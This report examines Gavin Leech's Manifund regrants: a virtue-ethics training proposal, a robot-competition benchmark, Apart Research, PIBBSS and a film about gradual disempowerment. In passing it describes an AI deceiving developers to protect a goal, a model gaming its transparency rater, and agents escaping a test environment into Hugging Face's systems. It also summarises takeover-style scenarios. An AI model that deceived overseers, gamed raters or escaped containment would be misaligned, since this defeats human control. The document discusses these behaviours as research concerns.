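# Gavin Leech's regranting on Manifund for AI safety and metascience

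## How Manifund regranting works and what Leech did with his budget

Gavin Leech cofounded the research consultancy Arb Research and used to produce the Dwarkesh Podcast, an interview show. He also ran the first editions of the "shallow review", a yearly catalogue of research in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Between May 2025 and May 2026 he gave about $167,500, mostly other people's money, to eight projects through Manifund, a US charity. Its website hosts funding proposals and shows who gave how much to each, often with the donor's reasons. Manifund gives a few people, called regrantors, budgets to make grants on their own judgement. A grant they recommend from their budget is called a regrant.

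This is a small amount of money for the field. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) puts Manifund's 2025 giving at about $6 million, compared with $409 million from the largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). The regranting round that included Leech paid out $2.0 million in 146 grants between April 2025 and June 2026, according to *Where regrantors give*, Manifund's public ledger of the programme. Leech's grants made up roughly 8% of that total.

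### From donor to grantee

A regrant begins when a donor who wants to fund AI safety work, but would rather have someone else pick the projects, gives money to Manifund. The donor either names the regrantors who should get it or lets Manifund choose them. Manifund asks large donors for an extra 5% towards its own costs. Regrantors such as Leech can only use their budgets to make grants and cannot withdraw the money for themselves.

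The regrantor then looks for something to fund, either among people they know or among the proposals anyone can post on the site. Each proposal has a minimum funding level, which it must reach before Manifund pays out any of the pledges. When Manifund launched the programme in 2023, it expected most regrants to start with a conversation between the regrantor and the grantee and to take less than two weeks after that.

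Regrantors write an explanation for each grant, which Manifund publishes along with both parties' names, the project description and the amount. The length is largely up to the regrantor. In May 2025, Leech wrote several paragraphs about a $10,000 research grant, but only seven words about a $500 grant made at about the same time. The longer explanation covered the counterfactual (what would have happened without the grant, especially whether someone else would have funded the work), the recipient's track record, Leech's worries and his conflict of interest.

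Formally, the regrantor only recommends grants. Manifund checks that each grant is legal, legitimate and within its charitable mission, which rules out political campaigns, for example. It can veto a grant for any reason, though it promises to defer strongly to the regrantor. If Manifund approves the grant, the money goes to the recipient's account on the site, and the recipient withdraws it. Manifund's staff get the grant agreement signed and send the wire. This matters because many recipients are individuals with no charity behind them, and most of the accounts wealthy donors give from can only pay registered charities.

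### The case for letting one person decide

Part of Manifund's case for regranting is that it suits small, urgent grants. A program officer at a big foundation may be responsible for hundreds of grants and has little time for someone who needs $5,000 by next month. Most larger funders also wait for applications, while a regrantor can approach a person and make an offer knowing the money is there. By 2025 Manifund was saying it could, when needed, get money into a recipient's bank account less than a week after a recommendation. It asks for regrants that are "local, small & fast", usually $5,000 to $50,000 for an early-stage project. It is less keen on organisations that have already raised $1 million or more, because the big funders should know about those.

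"Local" here means within the regrantor's own network. The argument also relies on regrantors' private knowledge of people. Manifund's favourite example is Timaeus, a research group that studies how structure forms inside neural networks during training. In 2023 Jesse Hoogland received $143,200 in regrants, with Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had mentored him, as the main funder. Hoogland's team became Timaeus, and he says the money let them start months earlier. Timaeus later merged with an organisation called Resolution, which won a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Manifund now estimates that its stake would be worth $7.6 million, more than the whole regranting budget to date.

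That figure treats a donation like a share in a startup, and Manifund chose the example in hindsight from more than 300 grants. Jesse Richardson, who had recently joined Manifund's staff, wrote in his 2025 review *What makes a good "regrant"?* that he thought the funded team would probably have found its later funding anyway. So it is safer to claim that the money gave the team a head start of some months, which could still be a good return on $143,200.

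Another of Manifund's arguments for part-time grantmakers is that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional's last $100,000. This seems plausible, because most people in a field know of a few good projects that nobody is funding. But it also suggests that a regrantor's grants should get worse as their budget grows, and Leech's budget grew.

The obvious objection to regranting is that one person decides, often about someone they know. Commenters raised it when Manifund announced the programme in 2023. One, who had worked on the committee of the Long-Term Future Fund, another AI safety funder, said they did their best grantmaking in a team and liked that fund's practice of averaging votes. One of Manifund's first budgets, $50,000, had gone to a Manifund engineer who was the partner of its cofounder Austin Chen, and an anonymous commenter asked bluntly whether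 Manifund was just choosing people it knew and liked.

Chen replied that he had consulted the charity's advisers before hiring her, that the two of them needed their own budgets to test the product, and that critics should look at the grants she had made. He had little patience for arguments about how it looked. He partly accepted the case for committees. He thought voting made sense for grants above perhaps $100,000, but leaned towards moving faster on those under about $20,000.

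Manifund's more general answer is to let anyone see who funded whom and why. Over a few years, each regrantor builds a record that donors can check before they give again. This openness is an advantage over a private committee, but it relies on regrantors declaring their ties, since a charity that defers strongly to them is unlikely to look for undeclared ones. Manifund could not ban grants to acquaintances without losing most of what it wants from regrantors. Its rules even allow regrantors to fund their own projects, with more scrutiny before payment.

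Richardson was uneasy about that last kind of grant. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had given $250,000 of his budget to a publication run by the centre, and Richardson pointed out that a donor who wanted to support Hendrycks's work could have given to the centre directly. In the same review, Chen listed some warning signs in past regrants: a grant of $100,000 or more, a recipient that is an established organisation with plenty of money, and a single regrantor who is extraordinarily busy. Leech's largest grant, $97,000 for a film, was just under the $100,000 mark. He was also nearly the film's only funder on Manifund, where Chen gave the other $3,000.

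### Leech as a grantee

Manifund started regranting in 2023 with 14 regrantors and about $2 million. Leech first appears as a regrantor in the 2025 round, when Manifund announced him among the first ten names. It had raised $2.25 million for the round by then. He was one of several regrantors that year who had previously received Manifund money.

Around the winter of 2023–24, before his 2025 budget, Leech gave $5,000 to ALERT, an emergency-response project led by the forecaster Nuño Sempere. Joel Becker, who was already a regrantor, lists $8,000 for the same project in *some fun lessons i learned as a junior regrantor*. Leech's profile lists his $5,000 under "outgoing donations" without specifying whose money it was. It was probably his own, since his 2025 budget adds up to a round $100,000 without it, and he wrote at the time that he was voting with his feet, which suggests he was spending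 his own money. He also wrote that ALERT's predecessor had been his most important project of the previous year.

Leech received his own grant in 2024, after asking for between $8,000 and $17,000 to update the shallow review. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of AI models, gave $8,000 from his regranting budget, enough for the basic version. Ryan Kidd, another regrantor, added a little more, and with other donors the proposal raised about $21,000 on the site. A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy noticed Chen's mention of the proposal in a forum post, which led to another $5,000.

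Manifund now describes this as an $8,000 regrant that led Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy) to "fund the rest". That gives the larger funder too much credit, since in Richardson's earlier account the other donors put in $12,000, more than twice as much as Open Philanthropy did.

In his final report on the grant, Leech wrote that the review came out on 29 December 2024, roughly on time, and that all the money went on salaries. He said readers received it fairly well, though it got fewer votes than the 2023 edition. Only one entry needed notable corrections, which he counted as evidence, "but not strong evidence", that the rest was free of errors. Searching conference papers turned up some underappreciated academic work, but less than he had hoped. He dropped a glossy version after comments from funders and was carrying the surplus over to the 2025 edition.

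Richardson largely agreed. The 2024 review got about half the upvotes of its predecessor, which was a bit worse than he would have hoped, but he would still have endorsed the grant if he had known that beforehand. Nanda, who had paid for most of the basic version, was less sure that the grant had been particularly good.

### Eight projects

The table lists every project in Manifund's ledger that Leech funded up to June 2026. The ledger rounds most amounts to the nearest thousand dollars (the grant to Apart Research was a pledge of $4,500), so the total could be off by one or two thousand dollars.

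| Project | Kind of work | Month | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature film about humanity gradually losing control to AI | Film | August 2025 | $97,000 | 58% |
| PIBBSS, an AI safety research and fellowship organisation | Field-building | December 2025 | $25,000 | 15% |
| History of ideas concerning the future | Book | May 2026 | $13,000 | 8% |
| Virtue-Ethical Rationality and Training Dynamics | AI safety research | May 2025 | $10,000 | 6% |
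| The Metascience Observatory, a database of replications | Metascience | December 2025 | $10,000 | 6% |
| Φ-Arena, on the inner workings of robot-control models | AI safety research | May 2026 | $7,000 | 4% |
| Apart Research, which trains newcomers to AI safety | Field-building | June 2025 | $5,000 | 3% |
| Orexin pilot experiment on sleep need | Sleep experiment | May 2025 | $500 | 0.3% |

Field-building means bringing people into a research field and training them. Metascience is the study of how science is done and how reliable its results are. The replications in that database repeat earlier studies to check whether their results hold.

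On his profile in June 2025, Leech called himself "most interested in technical AI alignment, control, and security projects", meaning research on getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, containing them if they don't, and protecting them from attack. He also mentioned strategy and coordination. But more than half of the money went to the film. Field-building got 18%, and technical and theoretical research got 10%. The larger of the two research grants went to a philosopher whose proposal included very little machine learning.

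How far this counts as a change of mind depends on whether the film is included. Without it, $70,500 remains, of which about 43% went to field-building and about 24% to research. Both field-building organisations also produce research, so a defender of the profile could count AI safety research and training together as two thirds of that remainder. Leech also wrote the profile as a statement of interests before the film grant, and a regrantor can fund only projects that come to them or that they seek out. Still, a donor who gave to Leech's budget in June 2025 because of that sentence would probably not have expected it to fund a feature film.

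### Where the money came from

Based on the same June 2025 profile, Leech started with $100,000. His account held $89,500, including $4,500 he had already promised to Apart, and he had paid out $10,500 in May for the philosopher's project and the sleep experiment. The total is consistent with the "$100k+" that Manifund had announced for each regrantor.

After his promise to Apart, Leech had $85,000 left. In August he made two payments to the film, of $85,000 and $12,000, so he must have received at least $12,000 in new money over the summer. Longterm Wiki's *Manifund Regranting Program*, which preserves a copy of Manifund's page from 20 March 2026, lists his budget as $150,000. By then he had given away about $147,500. His two grants in May 2026 came to about $20,000 and took his total about $17,500 over the listed budget.

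Manifund has not stated where that excess came from. Manifund could have topped up his budget again, as it proposes to do in 2026 for regrantors who are making exciting grants. A donor could have added to the budget, which a button on his profile allows, or Leech could have used his own money. The earlier rise from $100,000 to $150,000 looks like a decision by Manifund because it is a round sum.

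For the 2026 round, Manifund listed Leech among the people it would be excited to have as regrantors, in a group whose past grants "looked good". His entry credits him with grants to PIBBSS, Apart Research and "many small, speculative projects". Oddly, it does not mention the film, which received most of his money. The praise was not very selective, since Manifund also said it was happy with all its past regrantors, with one joking exception. It hoped to give each person on the list $50,000, half of Leech's starting budget the year before, if it could raise $2 million. It warned that not everyone named had agreed to take part.

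Manifund has not announced a 2026 budget for him, but he has continued to make grants. Between the July 2026 capture of the ledger and the start of December, he wrote on Manifund that he was "fully funding" the 2026 edition of the shallow review, a project he had once come to the site to seek funding for. He gave no amount, so the table omits this ninth grant. He conceded that anyone could now have an AI system compile a version of the review, but said that experiments the year before had produced an "extremely lacklustre" set of categories, and predicted that people would again have to do much of the categorization by hand. He also disclosed a conflict of interest, since he had run past editions, and said that neither he nor Arb would take any of the money.

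## Grants for AI safety research and training

Leech made four grants for AI safety research and training, totaling about $46,500. The length of his explanations had little to do with the size of the grants. His fullest explanation was for a $10,000 grant to a philosopher he had worked with. He wrote six sentences about the largest grant, $25,000 to PIBBSS.

### Virtue ethics for language models

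In May 2025, Leech funded "Virtue-Ethical Rationality and Training Dynamics", a project by the philosopher Peli Grietzer. Grietzer wanted three to four months to turn an idea from ethics into guidelines for training language models.

AI safety researchers often picture an advanced AI as a planner that picks whatever actions best achieve its goal. Grietzer thinks people reason differently about the things they value, and he sums up the alternative as "promoting x x-ingly". A mathematician who cares about mathematics, for example, tries to advance it by doing good mathematics. She proves a theorem, other people build on the proof, and the field gets a better sense of which problems are worth working on. She wouldn't bribe referees or seize other people's computers, even if that would lead to more theorems in the long run, whereas a planner that only maximised the total amount of good mathematics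 might.

Grietzer thinks the same structure could help with qualities that developers want in an AI, such as transparency. An AI that treats transparency as a goal to maximise might deceive its developers to stop them from making it less transparent later. If transparency is a rule instead, like "never lie", a capable AI may find a way around it. Grietzer would rather have a model that acts transparently now and protects its future transparency only by transparent means.

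His later essay in the online magazine The Gradient, *After Orthogonality*, sets out the full argument and includes a rough decision rule. An agent scores each possible action on how transparent the action is and on how transparent the agent expects its later actions to be if it takes this one. Both scores are capped, the second at a lower level. Suppose the caps are 10 and 3. The agent would accept an action that scores 9 instead of 10 if this raised the future score from 0 to 3. But it would never tell a lie that cut the first score from 10 to 2, because no gain in future transparency can be worth more than 3 points.

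To train a model this way, developers would have another model, probably a language model, rate its actions for transparency. They would then use these ratings as rewards in reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behaviour, and cap the total reward. Grietzer lists some conditions for this to work. What the model learns from transparent actions has to carry over to new situations, and being transparent has to leave the model better able to be transparent later. Developers need to be able to make the model more capable without making it less transparent, and the trained model has to help them build a better rater for the next round.

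These conditions are demanding, and the project needs experiments because argument can't settle whether they hold. A model might also learn to look transparent to the rater without being transparent, and using a better rater each round might not fix that. Grietzer admits that it is hard to say where a practice like mathematics stops. Opening a programming tool probably counts as doing mathematics and turning the Earth into computers shouldn't, but the training would have to teach a model to distinguish the two.

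In his explanation, Leech noted that the usual funders had already said no, a bad sign. He guessed that they refused because theory had gone out of fashion, virtue ethics rarely leads to anything testable, Grietzer was bad at selling his work, or they didn't know what Leech knew about him. Leech had worked with Grietzer on two technical machine-learning papers and judged him about as good at experiments as a decent PhD student in the field. He also admired an alignment essay Grietzer had co-written.

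Most of this evidence came from the relationship that Leech declared as a conflict of interest. Grietzer had worked on several projects at Arb, and the two had known each other for years on Twitter. Donors can't easily check an opinion formed that way, but regranting is meant to use this kind of private knowledge, and Leech told readers where he got it.

He had three concerns. The proposal contained so little machine learning that he would have worried if he hadn't known Grietzer. He believed Grietzer had struggled to find collaborators. He also expected distribution to be the weakest part, since few AI safety researchers would follow the philosophy and Grietzer didn't seem keen on the tedious work of producing conference papers.

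Grietzer corrected Leech about the collaborators. Kenny Easwaran and Tan Zhi-Xuan had already volunteered to advise Grietzer on decision theory, and he hadn't started recruiting machine-learning engineers because that depended on his budget. Leech had made a mistake about someone he knew well, but it made the grant look worse, which suggests he wasn't overselling it.

Leech rated the cost-effectiveness "very high", at $40,000 for a year of full-time work. That rate is equivalent to $10,000 for three months, but the project has taken much longer. In late 2025 Grietzer reported that he had refined the theory and had decision theorists look for flaws in it, and that his main problem was fitting the project around other work. In mid-2026 he wrote in two one-line updates that experiments with Joel Lehman, a machine-learning researcher, were in progress. He has not posted results.

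Some of this delay was foreseeable. Grietzer had said he would spend money beyond the first $10,000 partly on computing, and money beyond $20,000 on engineers as well, so Leech's grant mainly paid for philosophy. That work produced the essay, and Lehman's involvement resolves much of the concern about machine learning. The concern about distribution remains, since the essay takes about 35 minutes to read and relies heavily on the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's idea of a practice.

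### Robots that compete with each other

Leech's other research grant went to people he didn't know and was much more of a gamble. In May 2026 he gave $7,000 to Yuchen Liu and Muchen Han, second-year students at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. They had founded a research group, Φ(fight) Research, that month and were asking for $15,000.

Liu and Han study vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", and output the movements a robot should make. Researchers usually test these models with one robot and one task. Liu and Han want to know what happens when a second robot works against the first, such as when two drones compete for the same airspace or one robot guards something that another is trying to take. Existing tests with several agents mostly leave out physical bodies.

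Their benchmark, Φ-Arena, would set four existing models against each other in simulated physical worlds, and they would publish a table of the results. They also planned two papers that depend on it. In one, Liu would look inside models trained by competing with themselves to find the parts of the network an opponent could exploit. In the other, Han would study how limits on battery life and motor force change the strategies robots learn. All three papers were due in September 2026, the deadline for ICLR, a large machine-learning conference.

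In his brief explanation of the grant, Leech wrote that he had exchanged messages with Liu, liked his energy, and thought the work was cool and almost completely neglected. He was also impressed that Liu had submitted four papers at once, with "four more promised". Liu replied that this funding round covered three papers, and that the other directions on the group's website belonged to a programme the founders expect to last ten years. The four finished papers were still under review at NeurIPS, another large conference, so Leech was betting on Liu's output before reviewers had judged its quality.

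Leech didn't explain how the benchmark would make AI safer. There is a reasonable case that it would, because some weaknesses in a robot's model may only show up when something tries to exploit them. But training robots against opponents can also make them better at fighting, and a public benchmark gives developers a score to improve. A sentence on this would have helped, even for a $7,000 grant. He declared no conflict of interest, and nothing suggests he had one.

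The founders named the schedule as the most likely cause of failure, since two part-time students were trying to finish three papers in four months on top of their coursework. They said they would drop the paper on energy limits if they could finish only two, and would still release the parts of the benchmark they had built if they finished none.

In their budget, $5,000 would pay for running the matches, $10,000 would also cover the paper on the models' inner workings, and the full $15,000 would cover all three papers and conference travel. Leech's $7,000 was the only donation they received, enough by their estimates for the benchmark and little else.

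The money also arrived late. When they applied, the founders were still setting up a company and a bank account to receive it, and Liu withdrew the $7,000 about two months after the grant, only a month or two before the deadline. By November 2026 neither founder had posted a progress report on Manifund, and it is unclear whether any of the three papers was ready in time. The founders will consider Φ-Arena a success if at least three outside groups build on it within six months of its release, so even a September release couldn't be judged until March 2027.

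### Apart Research

Apart Research brings newcomers into AI safety through weekend hackathons, called sprints, that anyone can join. It invites the most promising teams to develop their ideas for about a month. The best of those teams then join a part-time fellowship of three to six months, in which they write a paper. By mid-2025, Apart Research reported 42 sprints with more than 3,500 participants, and 22 peer-reviewed papers. It was about to run out of money, and it asked the public for $954,800 to cover the next year.

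Someone posted a question on the Effective Altruism Forum titled *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding*. Apart replied that the Long-Term Future Fund, itself short of money, had rejected an application Apart had been confident about. Open Philanthropy had also given less than Apart hoped. Apart admitted that it had grown assuming its funding would keep rising as it had from 2022 to 2024.

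Leech pledged $4,500 in June 2025. He compared Apart with other programmes for people at the very start, such as BlueDot and AI Safety Camp, and pointed out that most of those he named also struggled to get institutional funding. Then he listed what he wanted from a programme like this and marked Apart on each point:

1. Leaders who understand the technical side: yes.
2. Friendliness: yes.
3. Otherwise good "vibes" and good habits of reasoning: yes.
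4. Doing real empirical work and looking for feedback on it, for instance from conference reviewers: yes.
5. Getting a lot of people through: yes.
6. Buy-in from people in machine learning, safety or governance: "mixed?"

This is a sensible list, but it mostly describes the organisation. It leaves out how many participants go on to do useful safety work and how many of them would have done so anyway. Apart had some evidence on this, having counted 26 placements at more than 20 organisations. One was an engineer who joined METR, a group that tests what AI models can do, largely because of a hackathon. Leech said only that he liked Apart's results. His question mark was also relevant to Apart's immediate problem, since it was in trouble at a time when some of the field's main funders either weren't convinced enough or didn't have enough money to fund it.

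Richard Ngo, another regrantor and a former OpenAI researcher, gave $100,000, about 22 times as much as Leech. Manifund quotes him as saying that a culture of hands-on experimentation was probably the best form of outreach for AI safety, and that Apart had done it really well.

Apart raised about $135,000 on Manifund. It had said that $120,000 would let it survive with fewer staff and cuts to every programme, and that it needed $238,700 to keep its research and events going for three months. The total would have fallen far short of $120,000 without Ngo's contribution, but Leech's pledge was not needed to reach it. His pledge would have covered less than two days of the three-month budget, though Apart said that $5,000 could support one fellow.

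Apart Research survived. Its team explained on Manifund that Esben Kran, the chief executive, had become chairman and was staying on as interim chief executive while the board looked for a successor. He was also building a for-profit sister company. By November 2025 Apart had about four full-time staff, half the number it had budgeted for in its appeal, but it was running its biggest hackathon yet that month, with more than 1,000 participants.

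Apart Research has since grown again. Its *About* page lists more than 8,700 sprint participants to date and a new research division that studies harmful manipulation by AI. Jaime Raldúa Veuthey, who was a research engineer there during the appeal, is now chief executive. According to *Agent Attribution Hackathon* (2026), the next sprint runs from 11 to 13 December and is about distinguishing rogue AI agents from ones that people are steering.

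Leech's mark for throughput has held up best. A sprint in September 2026 drew 971 sign-ups and 234 entries. It was about an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and got into the AI company Hugging Face's systems. In *Eight reports, one bar*, Schipper (2026) describes judging eight of the entries. Apart told him to expect 20 to 30 minutes per report, including written feedback, so newcomers get a fairly quick verdict at this stage. Buy-in also looks better than when Leech wrote "mixed?". Apart's board now includes Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety group Redwood Research, and two of its staff have built tests for the UK's AI Security Institute.

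### PIBBSS

PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) is aimed at people much further along in their careers. Its main programme is a three-month paid fellowship that pairs researchers from fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology and economics with mentors in AI safety. PIBBSS says its researchers range from people halfway through a PhD to professors, and about 50 had been through the fellowship by early 2025. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, used his fellowship to start work on how the law of civil damages could make AI companies pay for the harm they cause. Adam Shai, a neuroscientist, worked there on how language models represent beliefs about the world, and later founded the research organisation Simplex.

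Leech gave $25,000 in December 2025. He wrote that when he met someone new and impressive in AI safety, they had quite often come in through PIBBSS. His impression is some evidence, because he knows the field well from cataloguing it. But he was much more likely to meet the fellows who stayed and did well than those who went back to their old jobs. Some of the impressive ones might also have entered the field without a fellowship.

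Leech was also looking forward to the fellows' conceptual work during what he called the "theory revival". Seven months earlier he had suggested that funders turned Grietzer down because theory was out of fashion, so either theory had quickly come back into fashion or Leech had become more hopeful. The two grants are also connected through Tan Zhi-Xuan, who was one of Grietzer's advisers and sat on the PIBBSS board.

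Leech's other main argument was that PIBBSS, as far as he knew, usually had less than a year's funding in hand, even though its strategy relies on a few big successes that may take years. He wanted to see what it could do with more freedom.

However, PIBBSS had received a lot of money that year. Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* (2025) records three grants in April 2025, recommended by Open Philanthropy, that total $1,686,290, more than the $1.2 million PIBBSS had given as its bare-bones budget for a year. Leech could still have been right, because the money was for the summer fellowship and might not have paid for much else. But $25,000 couldn't give PIBBSS much freedom, since it would last about a week at the bare-bones rate. PIBBSS also told donors that $20,000 would pay for a month of runway, which is hard to reconcile with that budget.

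Leech mentioned as a bonus that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another AI safety funder, was matching donations. If the match was one for one, his grant brought in another $25,000, though the fund might have given that money anyway. He also disclosed that he had volunteered on the PIBBSS admissions team.

Ryan Kidd had given PIBBSS the same amount more than a year earlier, explaining his decision at much greater length and with more doubt. Kidd helps run MATS, a ten-week programme that trains AI safety researchers. He thought MATS had the better overall mix of research, and that PIBBSS mainly supported speculative work with a low chance of succeeding. He funded PIBBSS because that work could matter a great deal if AI alignment is unusually hard, and because the big AI companies and MATS already covered much of the other research.

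Kidd also thought PIBBSS was better placed to develop what he called "Connectors", who link theory with experiments and sometimes start new lines of research. He estimated that they need 12 to 24 months of support, and MATS is too short for that. The PIBBSS fellowship is too short as well, so this argument applies better to the longer research posts that PIBBSS also offered.

Kidd had doubts that Leech didn't raise. PIBBSS seemed to be drifting towards mainstream research on the inner workings of models, and Kidd thought this would be a mistake because the field needed a home for "weird ideas". He hadn't examined how PIBBSS chose its fellows and wasn't confident that the process was as good as it could be, so he urged the organisation to publish it and ask for feedback. He also said that his money wouldn't make much difference, given PIBBSS's large budget and track record. He therefore gave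 only the minimum funding, to give other donors time to look at the proposal.

Leech was well placed to respond to one of these doubts because he had volunteered to help with the admissions process, which Kidd couldn't vouch for. But he mentioned the volunteering only as a conflict of interest and didn't say whether the process selected people well. His opinion on that would probably have been more useful to a donor than the anecdote about people he had met.

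The organisation now calls itself Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt, but has kept the old name for the fellowship. For summer 2026 it offered fellows $4,000 a month plus help with housing in London. It also advertised two-year posts researching mathematical foundations for AI with the Fields Institute, a mathematics centre in Toronto. Those posts are the kind of longer support that Kidd had in mind.

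PrincInt also planned to run a separate summer fellowship in technical alignment with Iliad, according to Iliad's *Announcement*. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* describes a fellowship in Cape Town on how AI systems can cooperate. AI Safety South Africa led it, with PrincInt as a partner, and modelled it on the PIBBSS programme. PIBBSS then chose Cape Town for its first winter fellowship, scheduled for November 2026 to February 2027. Leech didn't tie his $25,000 to any particular programme, so it is unclear which of these it helped to pay for.

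## Grants for a film and a book about the future

In August 2025 Leech gave $97,480 to the film-maker Petr Salaba for a feature film about people gradually losing control of their societies to AI. In return, Salaba would write a script, make a test video and work out how to raise the several million dollars the film would cost. The grant was more than half of everything Leech granted. The next-largest video grant in that regranting round was $20,000, for a YouTube channel, and two regrantors each gave $5,000 to *Making God*, a documentary on AI risk.

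### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a route to AI catastrophe that is slower than the sudden takeover in most accounts and doesn't require any AI to plot against anyone.

Kulveit and colleagues start by asking why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. Part of the answer is that people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But the researchers think it matters more that these institutions need people. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so both have reasons to keep people healthy, educated and fairly content. If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, those reasons weaken, and strikes and votes lose much of their force.

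For more than a century, about 60% of US output has gone to paying for labour. Companies that keep humans in charge of decisions would lose business to companies that don't. As wages fall, people have less to spend, and businesses have less reason to make what people want. In the milder version of this future, people live well on benefits or investments but have little say in what the economy is for. In the worse version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, leaving them struggling to afford the basics.

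Culture has had a similar safeguard. Ideas have needed people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. That safeguard goes away once AI systems can create ideas and pass them to each other.

A government funded by taxes on AI companies would resemble the "rentier states" that live on oil money and have less need to listen to their citizens. It could also replace the police and soldiers who might refuse an order.

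Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of these systems to keep the others in check can simply move the problem from one system to another. For instance, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. That would help with lost wages, but it would leave people dependent on a state that no longer depended on them.

The oil states are useful evidence of what can happen when a government doesn't need its taxpayers. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so good institutions may last longer than the argument implies. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies the further assumption that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. If the disruption led voters to restrict AI, or damaged the economy that pays for it, the process might stop partway.

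### Salaba's plan

Salaba studied documentary film in Prague and had made video essays for the Dwarkesh Podcast. His Manifund profile also lists *Scalespace*, an AI-generated film about the evolution of cooperation that premiered at a Czech documentary festival in 2023. Jan Kulveit, the first author of the disempowerment paper, had the original idea for it. Kulveit would also advise on the new film, and his co-author Raymond Douglas would help write the script.

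In *Development of a Cautionary Tale Feature Film about Gradual Disempowerment*, Salaba split the work into two phases. The first would cost $100,000 to $200,000, finish by the end of 2025, and produce a draft script, a test video, a production plan, a publicity strategy and a pitch to funders. In the second, he would spend about $2 million making the film and another $3 million to $5 million on a campaign and distribution. He wanted the film in cinemas in the third quarter of 2026 and online afterwards.

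The film would probably mix AI-generated drama with documentary. Salaba estimated that generative AI made production about 20 times cheaper, so $2 million could buy something comparable to a traditional $40 million film. His plan therefore relied on the same low cost that, in the paper, is one reason for AI to displace human artists. He seems to have noticed this, since he guessed that films made by humans and AI together might peak around the planned release, before "AI culture" started taking over.

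He also worried that the project could grow too large and get stuck in development while its subject and technology went out of date. If a feature proved too difficult, he would make a shorter online film or a series, so the grant could still lead to something useful without a cinema release.

The script would include hopeful ideas from the start because Salaba didn't want to make another story about AI doom. Including them may be the hardest part of the job. Kulveit and colleagues suggest some partial remedies, such as measuring how much influence people still have and taxing AI revenue, but they write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. They also say the field lacks a convincing picture of a good outcome. The story also has no villain or decisive battle, so the writers would have to invent much of what usually holds a feature film together.

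### Two payments

Leech seems to have funded the film in two steps. He had $85,000 left in his budget in June 2025. In his first comment on the proposal, he wrote that he would have covered the minimum funding but was "tapped out", which fits him having offered the whole $85,000. Austin Chen offered $2,500 and an anonymous donor gave $20. The three amounts total $87,520, which is $12,480 short of the $100,000 Salaba needed for the cheapest version of the first phase.

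About a month later, Leech wrote that he was covering the rest of the minimum himself. His total on the project page is $97,480, which is his earlier $85,000 plus the $12,480 shortfall. Manifund's ledger rounds the second payment, so its exact amount is an inference from the other figures.

Without the second payment, Salaba would have received nothing through the site unless another donor had stepped in, and Leech would have had his $85,000 back to spend on something else.

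### Leech's reasons and Chen's

Leech wrote that Salaba's team were real film-makers producing some of the only AI art he admired. Salaba had said that AI-assisted work was 20 times cheaper than traditional production, and Leech partly confirmed this, saying it was more than 10 times cheaper. He trusted Salaba not to make the film manipulative, which would have been especially bad given the subject, and he expected the paper's authors to keep it accurate.

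Leech declared that he had worked with Salaba on the Dwarkesh Podcast. As with Grietzer, his evidence came from the connection he had declared. Leech had produced the podcast, so he was in a good position to judge what Salaba could do with a small budget. But he had seen only Salaba's video essays, and a feature film needs a script that can hold an audience for much longer.

Leech thought getting from the grant to screenings in 12 months was "crazy fast" but possible if the script came together soon. He thought deals and lawyers were the most likely cause of delay. He called major distribution "a whole other question", although Salaba had one lead. He also worried that other film-makers would take up the theme first.

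Chen agreed with much of the case for the film. He saw Salaba's podcast work as a strong credential and thought Hollywood was neglecting AI film-making, perhaps because its unions opposed it. He also thought AI safety relied too much on essays, when the general public watches far more video.

Even so, Leech gave 39 times as much as Chen. Chen said he was no expert on video and that the podcast's ordinary interviews seemed more popular than its AI-generated documentaries. He thought $2 million was expensive, especially since this round would pay only for a demo. He also expected other donors to be keen, because video projects had done well on Manifund before, but the only other donor gave $20. This makes it more likely that Leech's money made a difference, but it could also mean that other people looked at the proposal and weren't convinced.

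Chen also asked who would get the profits if a film that began with charitable money became a hit. Salaba expected the film to recover its costs. After paying his collaborators fairly, he would probably put any surplus back into charitable funding, the campaign, or films that couldn't pay for themselves. He promised a definite answer by the end of the first phase.

Leech didn't discuss who would pay for the second phase, even though the value of his grant depended heavily on it. If the first phase had a one-in-ten chance of leading to a finished film, donors would be spending about $1 million on development per finished film, which would be reasonable next to a total budget of $5 million to $7 million. If the chance were one in fifty, development spending per finished film would be $5 million, and the grant would look much worse. Leech gave no odds, so a donor can't tell which was closer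 to his view.

### Progress on the film

The planned release date has passed, and there is no public sign that Salaba has finished the first phase or raised the money for the second. By early 2026, after the deadline for the script and test video, he had posted no progress report on the project's page. The Czech Film Center's *Petr Salaba* page didn't list the film in May, though it might not include films still in development.

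Salaba may have done much of the work privately, since film-makers don't usually publish unfinished scripts. But a delay works against his aim of releasing the film before its form and content become dated.

Leech's confidence about costs looks justified. Digital Camera World's *A major film festival will soon debut the first fully AI-generated feature* (2026) describes *Dreams of Violets*, a 75-minute docudrama about protests in Tehran. The director, Ash Koosha, made it for $2,000 without actors or sets, and the Tribeca festival selected it. The makers of another AI-generated feature, *Hell Grind*, said they spent $500,000 on a film that would traditionally cost about $50 million. In *The sheer hell of Hell Grind, a fully AI-generated movie*, Bleasdale was sceptical of that comparison, which came from the founder of the company selling the software.

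These films make Salaba's plan look less special, however. He had told Chen that his team's advantage was being early and skilled with generative AI, but by mid-2026 others were finishing AI-generated features for much less than $2 million. A low budget no longer sets a film apart, so more depends on the script and on finding an audience.

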